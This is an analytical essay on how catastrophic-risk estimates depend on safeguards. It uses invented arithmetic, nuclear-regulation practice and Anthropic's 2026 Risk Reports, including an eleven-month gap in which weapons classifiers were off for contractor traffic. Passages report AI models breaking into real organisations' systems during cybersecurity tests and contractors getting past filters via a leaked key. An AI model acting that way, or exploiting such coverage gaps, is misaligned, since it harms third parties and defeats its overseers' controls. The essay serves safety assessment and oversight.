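# Assurance of the safeguards on which a catastrophic-risk estimate depends

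## How a risk estimate comes to depend on safeguards

A safeguard is any measure, technical or human, meant to prevent a harmful event or limit its effects. The relief valve on a pressure vessel is a safeguard, and so is the operator who watches the gauge. Organisations that run hazardous technology install many safeguards and include their effect when they estimate how likely a disaster is. An installation's unmitigated risk is the estimated risk if no safeguard worked. Its residual risk is the estimated risk after accounting for the safeguards, and organisations normally compare this figure with their limit for acceptable risk.

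Risk estimates sensibly count safeguards, such as a reactor's cooling system. An installation may therefore be acceptable only if certain equipment and people perform as well as assumed. Engineers in nuclear power, chemical processing and offshore oil and gas have long had to work out how strong this dependence is and how much extra proof to require for the equipment the estimate depends on. Developers of the most capable AI systems ran into the same problem in 2025.

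Take an invented case. A company offers an AI model that could help somebody make a weapon of mass destruction. With no safeguards at all, the company estimates, the service would lead to a catastrophe with a probability of 1 in 100 a year, and the company will accept no more than 1 in 10,000. So it installs an automatic filter that reads each conversation and blocks the dangerous ones, and it pays people to review what gets past the filter. The filter fails against 1 attempt in 100 and the human review against 1 in 10. (An attempt here means everything that one attacker tries, retries included. A filter that missed 1 message in 100 would stop hardly anyone with a free afternoon.) If the two fail independently of each other, the residual risk per year is

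$$R = \frac{1}{100}\times\frac{1}{100}\times\frac{1}{10} = \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

which is a tenth of the limit.

The filter and the review are both credited safeguards, meaning that their assumed performance lowers the stated risk estimate. The company may well have uncredited safeguards too. For example, it may also have trained the model to refuse such requests, but left the refusals out of the estimate because it did not trust them. If those refusals stopped working, the stated estimate would not change.

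The simplest way to find out how much the estimate depends on a safeguard is the zero-credit test, which recalculates total risk on the assumption that the safeguard, or a group of safeguards, has failed. Without the filter, the risk is 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit. Without the review, it is 1 in 10,000, which is at the limit. Without either, it is back to 1 in 100.

So the service is acceptable only with a working filter. In engineering, a safeguard like this can be formally designated safety-critical, which means that its failure could cause, or fail to prevent, a major accident, and that it must meet stricter requirements for that reason. The zero-credit test gives a reason for the designation, but a company or a regulator still has to make it, and the company in the example has not yet designated any safeguard.

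### The change of 2025

AI developers did not always need credited safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketched what one might look like for the models of that autumn. They used an inability argument, in which the developer argues that the model is not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm even if it attempts to. The unmitigated risk is then already below the limit, and a filter only lowers it further. They added that much more dangerous systems would need a different case, in which the developer argues either that its safeguards work or that the model, though able to do catastrophic harm, will not do it.

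That moment came within a year. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, recounts how four developers changed their claims about biological weapons within about three months. The companies had previously claimed that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. Each now accepted that its most powerful model might substantially help extremists, though not states, make such weapons, and claimed that safeguards contained the danger. Anthropic changed its position with Claude Opus 4 in May, OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent in July, and Google DeepMind with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August. xAI released Grok 4 in July and made its announcement about the model's capabilities in August.

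That claim depends on two kinds of safeguard. The first stops misuse by customers, who use the model through the developer's servers, where the developer can filter its inputs and outputs. The second protects the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, from theft, because a thief could run the model without the filters.

The post argues that the companies' published tests had never shown that the previous generation of models lacked dangerous capabilities, so the change of wording does not prove that the danger arrived that summer. The new wording does change what the companies have to show. An inability argument depends on tests of the model, whereas the new argument also needs evidence about filters and locks, and about whether they are switched on. The post judges some companies' measures adequate if enabled, but finds it unclear whether the companies ran them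 all the time.

Judgments about frontier AI risk rarely come with a figure like 1 in 100,000. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds to decide whether a risk is acceptable. These are levels of ability at which the developer must add protection or stop. The paper also warns that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. The zero-credit test still works without numbers. If an honest rating would change from "low" to "high" once the filter is removed from the argument, the rating depends on the filter. The invented figures are useful because some of the effects below are nearly impossible to see in words.

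### How good the filter is, and how sure anyone can be

The claim that "the filter fails 1 time in 100" describes the filter, while assurance concerns how much anyone should believe that claim. Assurance means both justified confidence that a safeguard performs as claimed and the work that produces that confidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, apply to AI the distinction used for aircraft and other critical systems. They think an assurance case, their more general term for a safety case, should show both how safe the system is and how confident people can be in that assessment. The first is a reliability figure, such as a probability of failure per hour. The second can be a subjective probability, where someone who is 95% confident expects to be wrong one time in twenty.

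It is worth putting that one time in twenty through the example. Say the company is 95% confident in its failure rate of 1 in 100, and that in the remaining 5% of cases the filter is worthless, perhaps because the test attacks looked nothing like real ones. Averaged over both possibilities, the filter's chance of failing is

$$0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 1 \approx 0.06$$

and the residual risk is about 6 in 100,000 instead of 1. Most of that comes from the doubt. Suppose the engineers now make the filter ten times better, so that it fails 1 time in 1,000 when it works as claimed, while the 5% doubt stays put. The risk falls only to about 5 in 100,000. Better evidence would do far more for the estimate than a better filter would. The same sum gives the point at which confidence runs out: once the chance that the filter is worthless passes about 9%, the average risk is over the limit.

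Treating a doubtful filter as completely useless is harsh, and averaging is itself a choice. Bloomfield and Rushby keep the two judgments separate, using reliability analysis for the first and expert judgment for the second. If either falls short of what the severity of the hazard requires, they say, engineers may have to revise the system. They also argue that moving from everyday reliability to critical reliability requires different methods of development and justification, not just more effort with the ordinary ones. For systems that engineers train rather than design in detail, they rate the confidence that testing alone provides as very low.

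### One cause, two failures

The figure of 1 in 100,000 came from multiplication, which is valid only if the filter and the reviewers fail independently. There is little reason to expect that they do. An attacker who disguises a weapons question as routine vaccine research may get it past both the filter and a tired reviewer for the same reason. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once.

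If half of the filter's failures also defeat the review, then out of every 100 attempts that beat the filter, 50 also beat the reviewers, who miss 5 of the other 50 at their usual rate. So 55 get through, compared with 10 if the two safeguards failed independently. The residual risk is 5.5 in 100,000, which is still under the limit, but by a factor of less than two instead of ten.

Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that a second, separately developed safeguard improves reliability overall. But they find it very difficult to say by how much, or to show that it helps in any particular instance, so on their account it probably adds a good deal of safety but rather less confidence in that safety. They also warn against simply assuming that failures are independent.

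Shared causes also complicate the zero-credit test, because a filter can fail in more than one way. If a technician switches it off by mistake, the reviewers still catch about nine attempts in ten, and the risk is about 1 in 1,000, as before. If attackers have learned how to beat it, half the attempts that beat the filter also beat the reviewers. The reviewers catch nine in ten of the rest, or only 45 in 100 overall, and the risk rises to 5.5 in 1,000, which is 55 times the limit. A company that tests its estimate only against an outage will understate the risk from a successful attack.

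### Putting a number on the dependence

Nuclear engineers have been calculating how strongly total risk depends on individual safeguards since at least the early 1980s. They call such a number an importance measure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013) lists five that analysts typically use. The ones that bear on credited safeguards need only three inputs: the current risk $R$, the risk with the safeguard failed $R_{\text{failed}}$, and the risk with the safeguard perfect $R_{\text{perfect}}$.

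Risk achievement worth is the zero-credit test written as a ratio:

$$\text{RAW} = \frac{R_{\text{failed}}}{R}$$

A value of 1 means that losing the safeguard would make no difference. Fussell–Vesely importance is the share of current risk that a perfect safeguard would remove:

$$\text{FV} = \frac{R - R_{\text{perfect}}}{R}$$

And Birnbaum importance is the whole distance between the worst and the best that the safeguard could do:

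$$B = R_{\text{failed}} - R_{\text{perfect}}$$

Definitions of risk achievement worth vary slightly. Rausand notes in *Component Importance*, a set of lecture slides to accompany his textbook on system reliability, that some versions subtract one from the ratio, and the NRC's glossary allows either a ratio or a difference. Comparing scores from two analyses therefore requires checking which version each analyst used.

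The name "risk achievement worth" goes back to Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, a study for the NRC. They wanted one score for deciding which features to improve and another, risk achievement worth, for deciding which features most need reliability assurance and maintenance. A safeguard can be so reliable that improving it would waste money, and still be the part of the plant that is most important to maintain.

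In the simple version of the example, with independent failures and no gaps, the filter has a risk achievement worth of 100 (1 in 1,000 divided by 1 in 100,000), and the review has 10. Both have a Fussell–Vesely importance of 1, because making either one perfect would remove all the risk. These shares of the risk need not add up to 1 across safeguards, since every accident in this example requires both to fail. The Birnbaum importance is 0.001 for the filter and 0.0001 for the review.

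The filter scores higher because it is the more reliable of the two safeguards. Rausand shows that for components in parallel, where the system works as long as any one component does, the most reliable component has the highest risk achievement worth and the highest Birnbaum importance. So the more reliable a company claims a safeguard is, the more its risk estimate depends on that claim. If the company claimed that its filter failed only 1 time in 1,000, the stated risk would fall to 1 in a million and the filter's risk achievement worth would rise from 100 to 1,000.

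Rausand points out that Birnbaum importance, by contrast, depends on the other safeguards and on how the system fits together, but not on the reliability of the safeguard in question. The filter's Birnbaum importance is 0.001 whether it fails 1 time in 100 or 1 time in 2, so this is the score to look at when the filter's failure rate is in doubt. The original definition treats components as independent, so Rausand does not consider the measure usable where common-cause failures are present, although analysts sometimes calculate the simple difference anyway.

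All of these scores usually describe one item at a time, which can mislead. In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the NRC's chairman, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards cautioned that a group of components may be significant even when none of its members is. The example comes close to such a case. The human review looks almost dispensable when tested alone, since the risk without it just meets the limit. Anyone who suspects that the review and the filter could fail from a common cause should also test them together, and the risk without both is a hundred times the limit.

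### A route that neither safeguard covers

The discussion so far has assumed that every attempt must pass the filter and the review. In a real service, some attempts may not go through them. A company may offer the same model through a partner's cloud, or through an internal tool that was never connected to the filter. Coverage is the share of routes to harm on which a safeguard is operating. It is separate from how well the safeguard works on those routes.

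Let 1% of attempts take a route that neither safeguard covers, and let the two fail independently again on the other 99%. Then

$$R = 0.01 \times (0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.01 \times 0.1) \approx 0.00011$$

or about 1.1 in 10,000. This is over the limit, and eleven times the original estimate, though neither safeguard became weaker. The reason is simple enough once it is on the page. One per cent of an unmitigated risk of 1 in 100 is 1 in 10,000, so the uncovered route uses up the entire limit by itself. Not even a perfect filter and perfect reviewers could make room for anything else. With the safeguards as they are, the largest gap that the company can afford is about 0.9% of attempts.

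The filter's scores also move, and not in the direction that the danger did:

| | No gap in coverage | 1% of attempts bypass both safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Current risk per year | 1 in 100,000 | 1.1 in 10,000 |
| Risk with the filter failed | 1 in 1,000 | 1.09 in 1,000 |
| Risk with the filter perfect | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Risk achievement worth of the filter | 100 | about 10 |
| Fussell–Vesely importance of the filter | 1 | about 0.09 |
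| Birnbaum importance of the filter | 0.001 | 0.00099 |

Losing the filter would still push the risk to about eleven times the limit, slightly worse than before, so it would be a bad mistake to relax the checks on it because the first two scores fell by nine tenths. Those scores, risk achievement worth and Fussell–Vesely importance, both have the current risk in the denominator, so new risk from any source lowers them. Closing the hole would bring the filter back to 100. The Birnbaum figure has no such denominator and barely moves. A low score on either of the first two measures can therefore mean that a safeguard matters little or that there is a hole somewhere else, and the score alone is not enough to determine which.

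This matters wherever a regulator uses a cut-off on such scores to sort equipment into categories. The obvious protection is to report the absolute zero-credit risk next to the ratio. In its letter, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards similarly thought that decisions were best based on measures of total risk, such as the frequency of damage to the reactor core, with importance measures as a substitute where the effect on total risk is hard to calculate.

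The mistake is worse if the company does not know that the uncovered route exists. It then goes on reporting 1 in 100,000 and a risk achievement worth of 100, and its numbers are all consistent with one another, but the true risk is over the limit. The committee had seen something like this in reactor studies, where incomplete treatment of fires, human performance or the periods when a plant is shut down would distort the scores. In aviation, Bloomfield and Rushby write, no modern aircraft accidents have been caused by engineers failing to build what the specification called for. The accidents trace back to requirements that did not deal with all the hazards, as with the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where nobody had dealt properly with a fault in a single sensor. AI may not follow that pattern, since nobody can yet verify an AI filter the way engineers verify flight software. If it does, the routes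 that a developer left out of its analysis deserve at least as much suspicion as the filter's failure rate.

A margin between the estimate and the limit gives some protection against these problems. Ziosi and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for such a margin, partly because somebody might circumvent or deactivate a safeguard. They find that developers often leave it out. The invented company had a margin of a factor of ten, which was enough to absorb the common cause but not quite enough to absorb a 1% gap in coverage.

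Arithmetic of this kind can show that a service depends on its filter, but the company's resulting obligations depend on rules and practice, which differ between industries. Every industry, and every AI developer, has to answer three questions. Which safeguards are identified as the ones the estimate depends on, and by what test? What extra proof do those safeguards need before they may be counted in the estimate, and for as long as they remain in it? Where does the operator record that proof, so that someone who did not write the estimate can find the assumption and check it? The company in the example has recorded its assumption as "1 in 100" in a spreadsheet cell. Buhl and colleagues would put assumptions about the effectiveness of safeguards into the stated scope of the safety case, as conditions under which the case holds.

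## Anthropic's weapons filters and the revised risk rating

Anthropic publishes what it assumes about its safeguards in a series called Risk Reports. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, covered the whole company, including models that only its own staff used, and rated the risk of four kinds of catastrophe. One was non-novel chemical or biological weapons production, in which an individual or a small group with few resources uses an AI model to get hold of a weapon of a known type. Anthropic rated this risk "very low but not negligible".

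In its case for that rating, Anthropic split its models into two groups. The weaker models, of which Claude Sonnet 4 was the most capable, had a lighter set of protections called ASL-2 (AI Safety Level 2), which included harmlessness training and channels for reporting vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best model at the time, had shown a high level of biological and chemical knowledge in tests and had the heavier ASL-3 protections. The ASL-3 list began with classifiers, which are AI systems that filter conversations as they happen.

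Anthropic also counted safeguards other than the classifiers. It paid outsiders to find holes in the classifiers and ran its own mock attacks, known as red-teaming. It fixed the jailbreaks it found, which are ways of wording requests to get past a model's protections, and searched for universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any question. Staff manually vetted the users whom the company exempted from the classifiers. Other staff and systems monitored traffic afterwards, and security controls protected the model weights from theft. The assessment of the ASL-3 models dealt mainly with how available highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks were and how the company remedied them.

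Nearly all of this concerns an attacker who runs into the classifiers and tries to beat them.

### Eleven months on the feedback platforms

In February 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not cover one large group of people, the paid contractors who talk to its models on human-feedback platforms and rate the answers for use in training. The classifiers did not run on any traffic through these platforms from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026.

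Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 *Risk Report*, the second in the series. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people, the great majority of whom could hold open-ended conversations with the model, had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. The French technology site Clubic gives the same figures in *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*.

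The cause was a traffic marker, or flag, that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It switched off the blocking and also stopped the classifiers' alerts from being logged, so anyone watching the alerts would have seen no sign of an unfiltered conversation about pathogens. Later investigation was possible only because the raw transcripts survived.

A setting created for an ordinary purpose was the common cause that disabled several of the safeguards credited in the February list. The classifiers were off, and so was any after-the-event monitoring that relied on their alerts. The hand-vetting of exempt users was also lost in effect, because the 50,000 contractors were exempt users and outside vendors had vetted them. Anthropic wrote that many of those vendors had no screening "capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", CB-1 being its label for the low-level attackers in the non-novel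 category. In a footnote it conceded that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. The controls against theft of the weights still worked, but somebody with a contractor's login did not need to steal the weights.

In a separate failure on the same platforms, some contractors did misuse their access. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few workers at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software call the models directly, and had used models outside their assigned work. They had access for several weeks, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without classifiers to block biological misuse. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of hearing of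 it and closed the route the same day, and that nobody took model weights or reached customer data.

### What a search of old transcripts can find

To learn whether anyone had exploited the eleven-month gap, Anthropic used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to check every message that people had sent through the platforms in that time for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who use the same infrastructure. All but 62 of the other 440 came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately ask for harmful content. Staff read those 62 transcripts and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts.

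| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | not stated |
| Red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30 |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | at least 92 |

They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of the conversations could have helped with either legitimate research or a weapon. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short. That is reasonable, since a novice trying to make a weapon would presumably need to ask about many steps.

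The middle row of the table is the weak spot. By Anthropic's own account, a red-teaming job was a plausible way in for an attacker, and an attacker's request for a pathogen protocol would look much like an honest red-teamer's. Yet staff read 30 of the 378 transcripts in that row. If ten of the 378 had been genuine misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all ten about 43% of the time. Clubic describes the exercises as the work of internal teams, which would make them less worrying, but this seems inconsistent with the count, which already excludes Anthropic's own 757. A small team could have read the other 348 in a few days. That might not have settled much, because the text of a conversation seldom shows why somebody had it. To find that out, the company would need to check the people against their assignments.

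The scan could also miss misuse. It flagged about one transcript for every 110,000 exchanges, which is reassuring only if Sonnet 5 missed few harmful ones. A disguise good enough to fool a classifier at the time may well fool a model that reads the transcripts afterwards. The review is therefore good evidence against open, clumsy misuse on a large scale, but weaker evidence against misuse by one careful person, which is what the threat model is about.

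### Why the rating moved

Anthropic drew a conclusion about the past and another about the present. As to the past, it wrote that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it now assesses the risk at that time as low where it had published very low. (The Next Web gives the new rating simply as "low". In Clubic's version it is low but not negligible, which keeps the form of the original.)

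A risk estimate for February describes what could have happened under the arrangements in place then, so the rating can be raised even though, so far as anyone can tell, nobody was hurt. For eleven months, a person with bad intentions and the right job would have had an unfiltered model. Nobody appears to have used this opening, which is some evidence that such people are rare, and presumably part of why the corrected rating is "low" rather than something worse.

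The correction is also about as close as the public record comes to a zero-credit test of these classifiers. Anthropic had to judge its risk with the filters off for contractors, and it raised the rating one step, to "low". This is a rough test, because it doesn't show what the rating would be with the filters off for everybody.

The conclusion about the present is in some ways the more serious of the two. Having found one gap, Anthropic now thinks it more likely that there are others like it which it does not know about, as The Next Web reports. Some invented numbers show how strong this effect can be. Suppose an outsider starts out 90% sure that a company keeps a thorough list of the routes to its models. A company with a thorough list has, say, a 5% chance of overlooking a route this large, and a company with a patchy list has a 50% chance. Then the overlooked route comes to light. The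 probability that the list is patchy is now

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.50}{0.10 \times 0.50 + 0.90 \times 0.05} \approx 0.53$$

when it had been 0.10. Fixing the flag closes the route, but it does nothing to bring the 0.53 back down. Only a fresh and thorough search for other routes could do that.

### Strength and coverage need different tests

None of the tests that Anthropic credited in February was likely to catch the flag. Bounty hunters and red teams testing the classifiers' strength attack them through interfaces where they are running. If both fail for a year, that is real evidence that the classifiers are strong, but contractor traffic would still have gone unfiltered all year.

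Testing coverage is duller work. Somebody has to list every route by which a request can reach a model, send a harmless test message that the classifiers ought to block down each one, and check that the block happened and that an alert came out at the other end. Somebody then has to do it again whenever the settings change. The flag would have failed this test on its first day. (A test of this sort also needs no biologists and no clever attackers, so cost is a poor excuse for omitting it.)

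The share of traffic that a gap covers is also a poor guide to its importance. In the invented company's case, a small uncovered share could use up the whole risk limit even with attackers spread evenly over the routes. Real attackers can choose their route, and a red-teamer who notices that nothing ever gets blocked has evidence, which a customer on the ordinary website lacks, that their route is unfiltered.

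In September 2026 Anthropic published evidence that its monitoring detects some potentially concerning activity. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that the company identified about 35 research efforts with such activity over 30 days. Anthropic wrote up five cases in which users had got round regional restrictions and tried to obscure the purpose of their work. The people in these cases were working scientists, and Anthropic could not be certain whether anyone meant harm. It took the results as a sign that its safeguards are working but will have to improve. The results do suggest that the safeguards are working, but only for the traffic that the monitoring covers.

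### The other rating that went up

Most of the press coverage in August went to a different revision, in which Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". Misalignment is, roughly, when a model works towards something its developers did not intend and would object to. In February, Anthropic had rated the corresponding category, then called sabotage, "very low but not negligible".

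Anthropic raised the rating because it had become less sure of its February argument, although nobody had found a false premise in it. The company pointed to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations", and added that its own arguments "likely still support" the old rating. It had also asked an instance of its model Mythos 5, with access to internal documents and messages, to review the draft section, and it published the model's criticisms. One was that the increase owed more to other developers' systems than to Anthropic's. Clubic reports that the company found this a little excessive, since part of the uncertainty came from incidents with its own models.

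The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agreed with the new rating and thought it followed from the logic of Anthropic's own report. Anthropic had divided total misalignment risk into parts and rated one of them, the risk that someone deliberately engineers a misaligned model, as low. The total cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so it could not be rated "very low".

The two ratings therefore moved by about the same step for different reasons. The weapons rating changed because an assumption about where the classifiers ran turned out to be wrong, and because there was doubt about other gaps. On misalignment, the argument did not change, but confidence in it fell. Bloomfield and Rushby would have assessors keep those two judgments separate, but a reader who sees only the word "low" cannot tell which of them changed. Anthropic had used a better form in February, when it rated the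 risk from novel weapons, meaning new agents that could do far more damage than past catastrophes of the kind, as "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

In February, the rating for novel weapons rested on the argument that Opus 4.6 was not yet good enough to help a well-resourced team, and the only current safeguard listed was continued testing of what models could do. By August, The Next Web reports, Anthropic accepted that its models may give such teams significant help. It had meanwhile rewritten the threshold for this category, which once covered AI that could "significantly help" these attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The company judged that its models do not meet the new version. Thezvi thinks substitution is a reasonable scenario to put first, but worries about looking at nothing else. Under either wording, the risk estimate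 must depend more on safeguards such as the filters if the models can give significant help.

### What the policy requires Anthropic to write down

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, sets the rules for its Risk Reports. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, a week before the cut-off date for the August report. The policy has required Risk Reports since version 3.0 in February. In each, Anthropic must explain how its models' capabilities, the threats and the active safeguards fit together, and give an overall level of risk. It publishes the reports every three to six months, with some redactions. The policy also separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, because Anthropic argues that one company cannot secure low risk alone.

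For non-novel weapons, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, including classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", the first system of this type. This sets a useful minimum for the strength of the filter, but the same entry sets no minimum for its coverage. The industry-wide recommendation beside it calls for a strong argument that small groups will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe through "product surfaces" or stolen weights. That wording does not seem to cover a platform on which contractors rate answers, which is hardly a product surface and does not involve stolen weights.

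The policy does address internal tools, but at a much higher threshold, for models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic recommends that developers at that threshold account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than their products, and restrict or monitor what employees and contractors can do. Its own plan for that threshold includes keeping central logs of all critical AI development activity and having AI systems search them for problems. The gap on the feedback platforms suggests that some of these measures should apply at a lower threshold, because an unfiltered internal route becomes dangerous as soon as the model behind it can help a novice make a weapon. Since May 2025, Anthropic has been deploying models on the assumption that they might be able to give such help.

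In its policy, Anthropic names the classifiers and promises to keep them strong, which is part of what engineers mean by treating equipment as safety-critical. Formally designating the classifiers as safety-critical would help because it would also require Anthropic to show where they are running.

### When an outsider has to look

Anthropic says it aims to have credible, independent outsiders review its Risk Reports. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi notes that version 3.0 of the policy promised to "work towards a practice of" seeking such reviews, and he read that version as a plan whose central principle was trust. The commitment is firmer at the threshold for automated AI research, where the company's plan calls for review by at least one external party that is expert, candid and disinterested. Anthropic itself determines when its models have reached that threshold.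 The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in choosing Anthropic's directors, may also ask for an external review, but did not request one for the August report.

Outsiders have still reviewed parts of both reports. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined the February section on automated research and development, where Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophe very low. METR (2026) agreed with the rating but rejected the argument for it. Anthropic had relied on a survey about use of the model inside the company. METR thought the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, objected to the framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. The summary of results listed one missing response as negative. Anthropic also ignored the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating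 it.

METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the report. It agreed because of evidence from after the release of Opus 4.6, namely its own evaluations and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated a key field.

METR published two versions of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The original, which METR recommends that readers use, covers the report as METR received it. The updated version accounts for changes that Anthropic expected to make to the public text. In it, METR still finds that the report does not adequately support its conclusion.

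A Risk Report can therefore give a correct rating and a poor argument for it, and it took a reviewer with its own evidence to judge the two separately. The rating in the weapons section, by contrast, would have been wrong even if the argument about jailbreaks had been flawless, because that argument left out the feedback platforms. A reviewer who checks a document's reasoning is unlikely to find a route that the document does not mention.

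Anthropic has since given outside reviewers differing levels of access. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, solely on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The same month, Anthropic gave six METR employees access close to that of its own risk assessors. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that, under the new terms, the company cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can insist on narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. The chapter on chemical and biological weapons, which describes the filter gap, went to SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit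 in the lowest of three access tiers. Evaluators in that tier do narrowly scoped work and need approval to publish. Anthropic has said that it will consider widening those terms after the review.

Deeper access has already made a difference on automated research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and much other non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models of July 15, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In her reading, the models have crossed the policy's line for dramatic acceleration. That line is part of the threshold at which external review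 is no longer just an aspiration, so it matters greatly who decides when a model has reached it.

Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing these failures, which it says it did partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. The Next Web found no rival that had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Thezvi, who began as a sceptic of Risk Reports, wrote that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad but had not expected the company to reveal all of them. A developer that never looked at its contractor traffic could keep reporting "very low" risk indefinitely.

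A company can miss serious incidents in its own records even when it is trying to find them. In July 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the open internet by mistake, and reported three break-ins at real organisations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth break-in, from January. Staff found the missing set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

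## Nuclear plant systems that the risk estimate relies on

Anthropic writes its own rules for deciding which safeguards need special protection, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets such rules for the owners of American nuclear plants. The oldest of these NRC rules does not use risk estimates.

### The list of accidents

A reactor's designer has to show that the plant can survive a fixed list of accidents and disturbances, known as design-basis events, such as a break in a large coolant pipe. The federal regulations (eCFR, *Scope*) classify equipment as safety-related if the plant relies on it during or after these events to keep the reactor's coolant boundary intact, to shut the reactor down safely, or to prevent or limit accidents that could expose people off site to radiation.

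The owner of equipment with this label must run a formal quality assurance programme for it, show that it would work in an earthquake or in the heat and steam of an accident, test it on a schedule and report its failures. NRC's *Guidelines for Categorizing Structures, Systems, and Components in Nuclear Power Plants* calls such duties "special treatment", meaning requirements that provide more assurance than normal industrial practice would.

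Probability plays little part in these requirements. For each listed accident, the designer assumes that one further component also fails, and the plant must still cope. Crutchfield (1995) notes in *Consolidation of SECY-94-084 and SECY-95-132* that NRC set this single-failure rule without assessing how likely components are to fail. Engineers may, however, leave out failures that they judge not to be credible. A pump needed in even one listed accident must therefore meet the full safety requirements, even if losing it would hardly change total risk. The owner can buy a pump as ordinary equipment if no listed accident calls for it, even if total risk depends heavily on it.

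This approach has a major advantage: it works even if everybody's risk model is wrong. But how well it works depends on which accidents are on the list. According to NRC's *Severe Accidents*, the agency judged in 1985, six years after the accident at Three Mile Island, that "the major remaining risk to the public" from reactor accidents came from severe accidents beyond the list.

### Taking the backup systems away

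Westinghouse's AP1000, a new type of reactor, made the weakness hard to ignore. In an emergency, it cools itself passively, using gravity, differences in water density and stored energy instead of pumps. The passive systems can deal with the listed accidents by themselves, so Westinghouse could classify almost all the powered systems, including the backup diesel generators, as non-safety. In older plants, many of the same systems are safety-related, even though the diesel generators are much the same.

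NRC's staff were uncomfortable with this because, as Crutchfield explains, engineers had little operating experience with passive cooling and the forces involved are small. In an ordinary plant, a pump can push open a one-way valve that has stuck, but water draining from a tank may not press hard enough to do so. Because the staff were unsure of the passive systems, the powered ones mattered more as a backup.

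In 1993 the NRC staff worked out a procedure with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body. Taylor (1994) submitted it to the five-member Commission that runs the agency in *Policy and Technical Issues Associated with the Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems* (SECY-94-084). That paper and its 1995 revision, SECY-95-132, are still the basis of the policy. A chapter of the agency's Standard Review Plan, NRC's *Regulatory Treatment of Nonsafety Systems for Passive Advanced Light Water Reactors* (2014), gives reviewers instructions for applying the policy.

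A non-safety system can come under the policy for any of five reasons. The plant may need it

- to comply with special rules on failed reactor shutdowns and total loss of alternating current
- to stay safe beyond the first 72 hours or after an earthquake
- to meet the goals for core damage and large releases of radioactivity
- to meet the goal for the containment, the building that should hold radioactive material in
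- to stop other systems from interfering with the passive ones.

Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, and a large release less than once in a million. To check whether a design meets these goals, the designer estimates the risk with a probabilistic risk assessment, which models how accidents could start and which combinations of failures would let them get worse. The designer then makes a second, "focused" version. It assumes that accidents start as often as before, but that every non-safety system meant to deal with them always fails.

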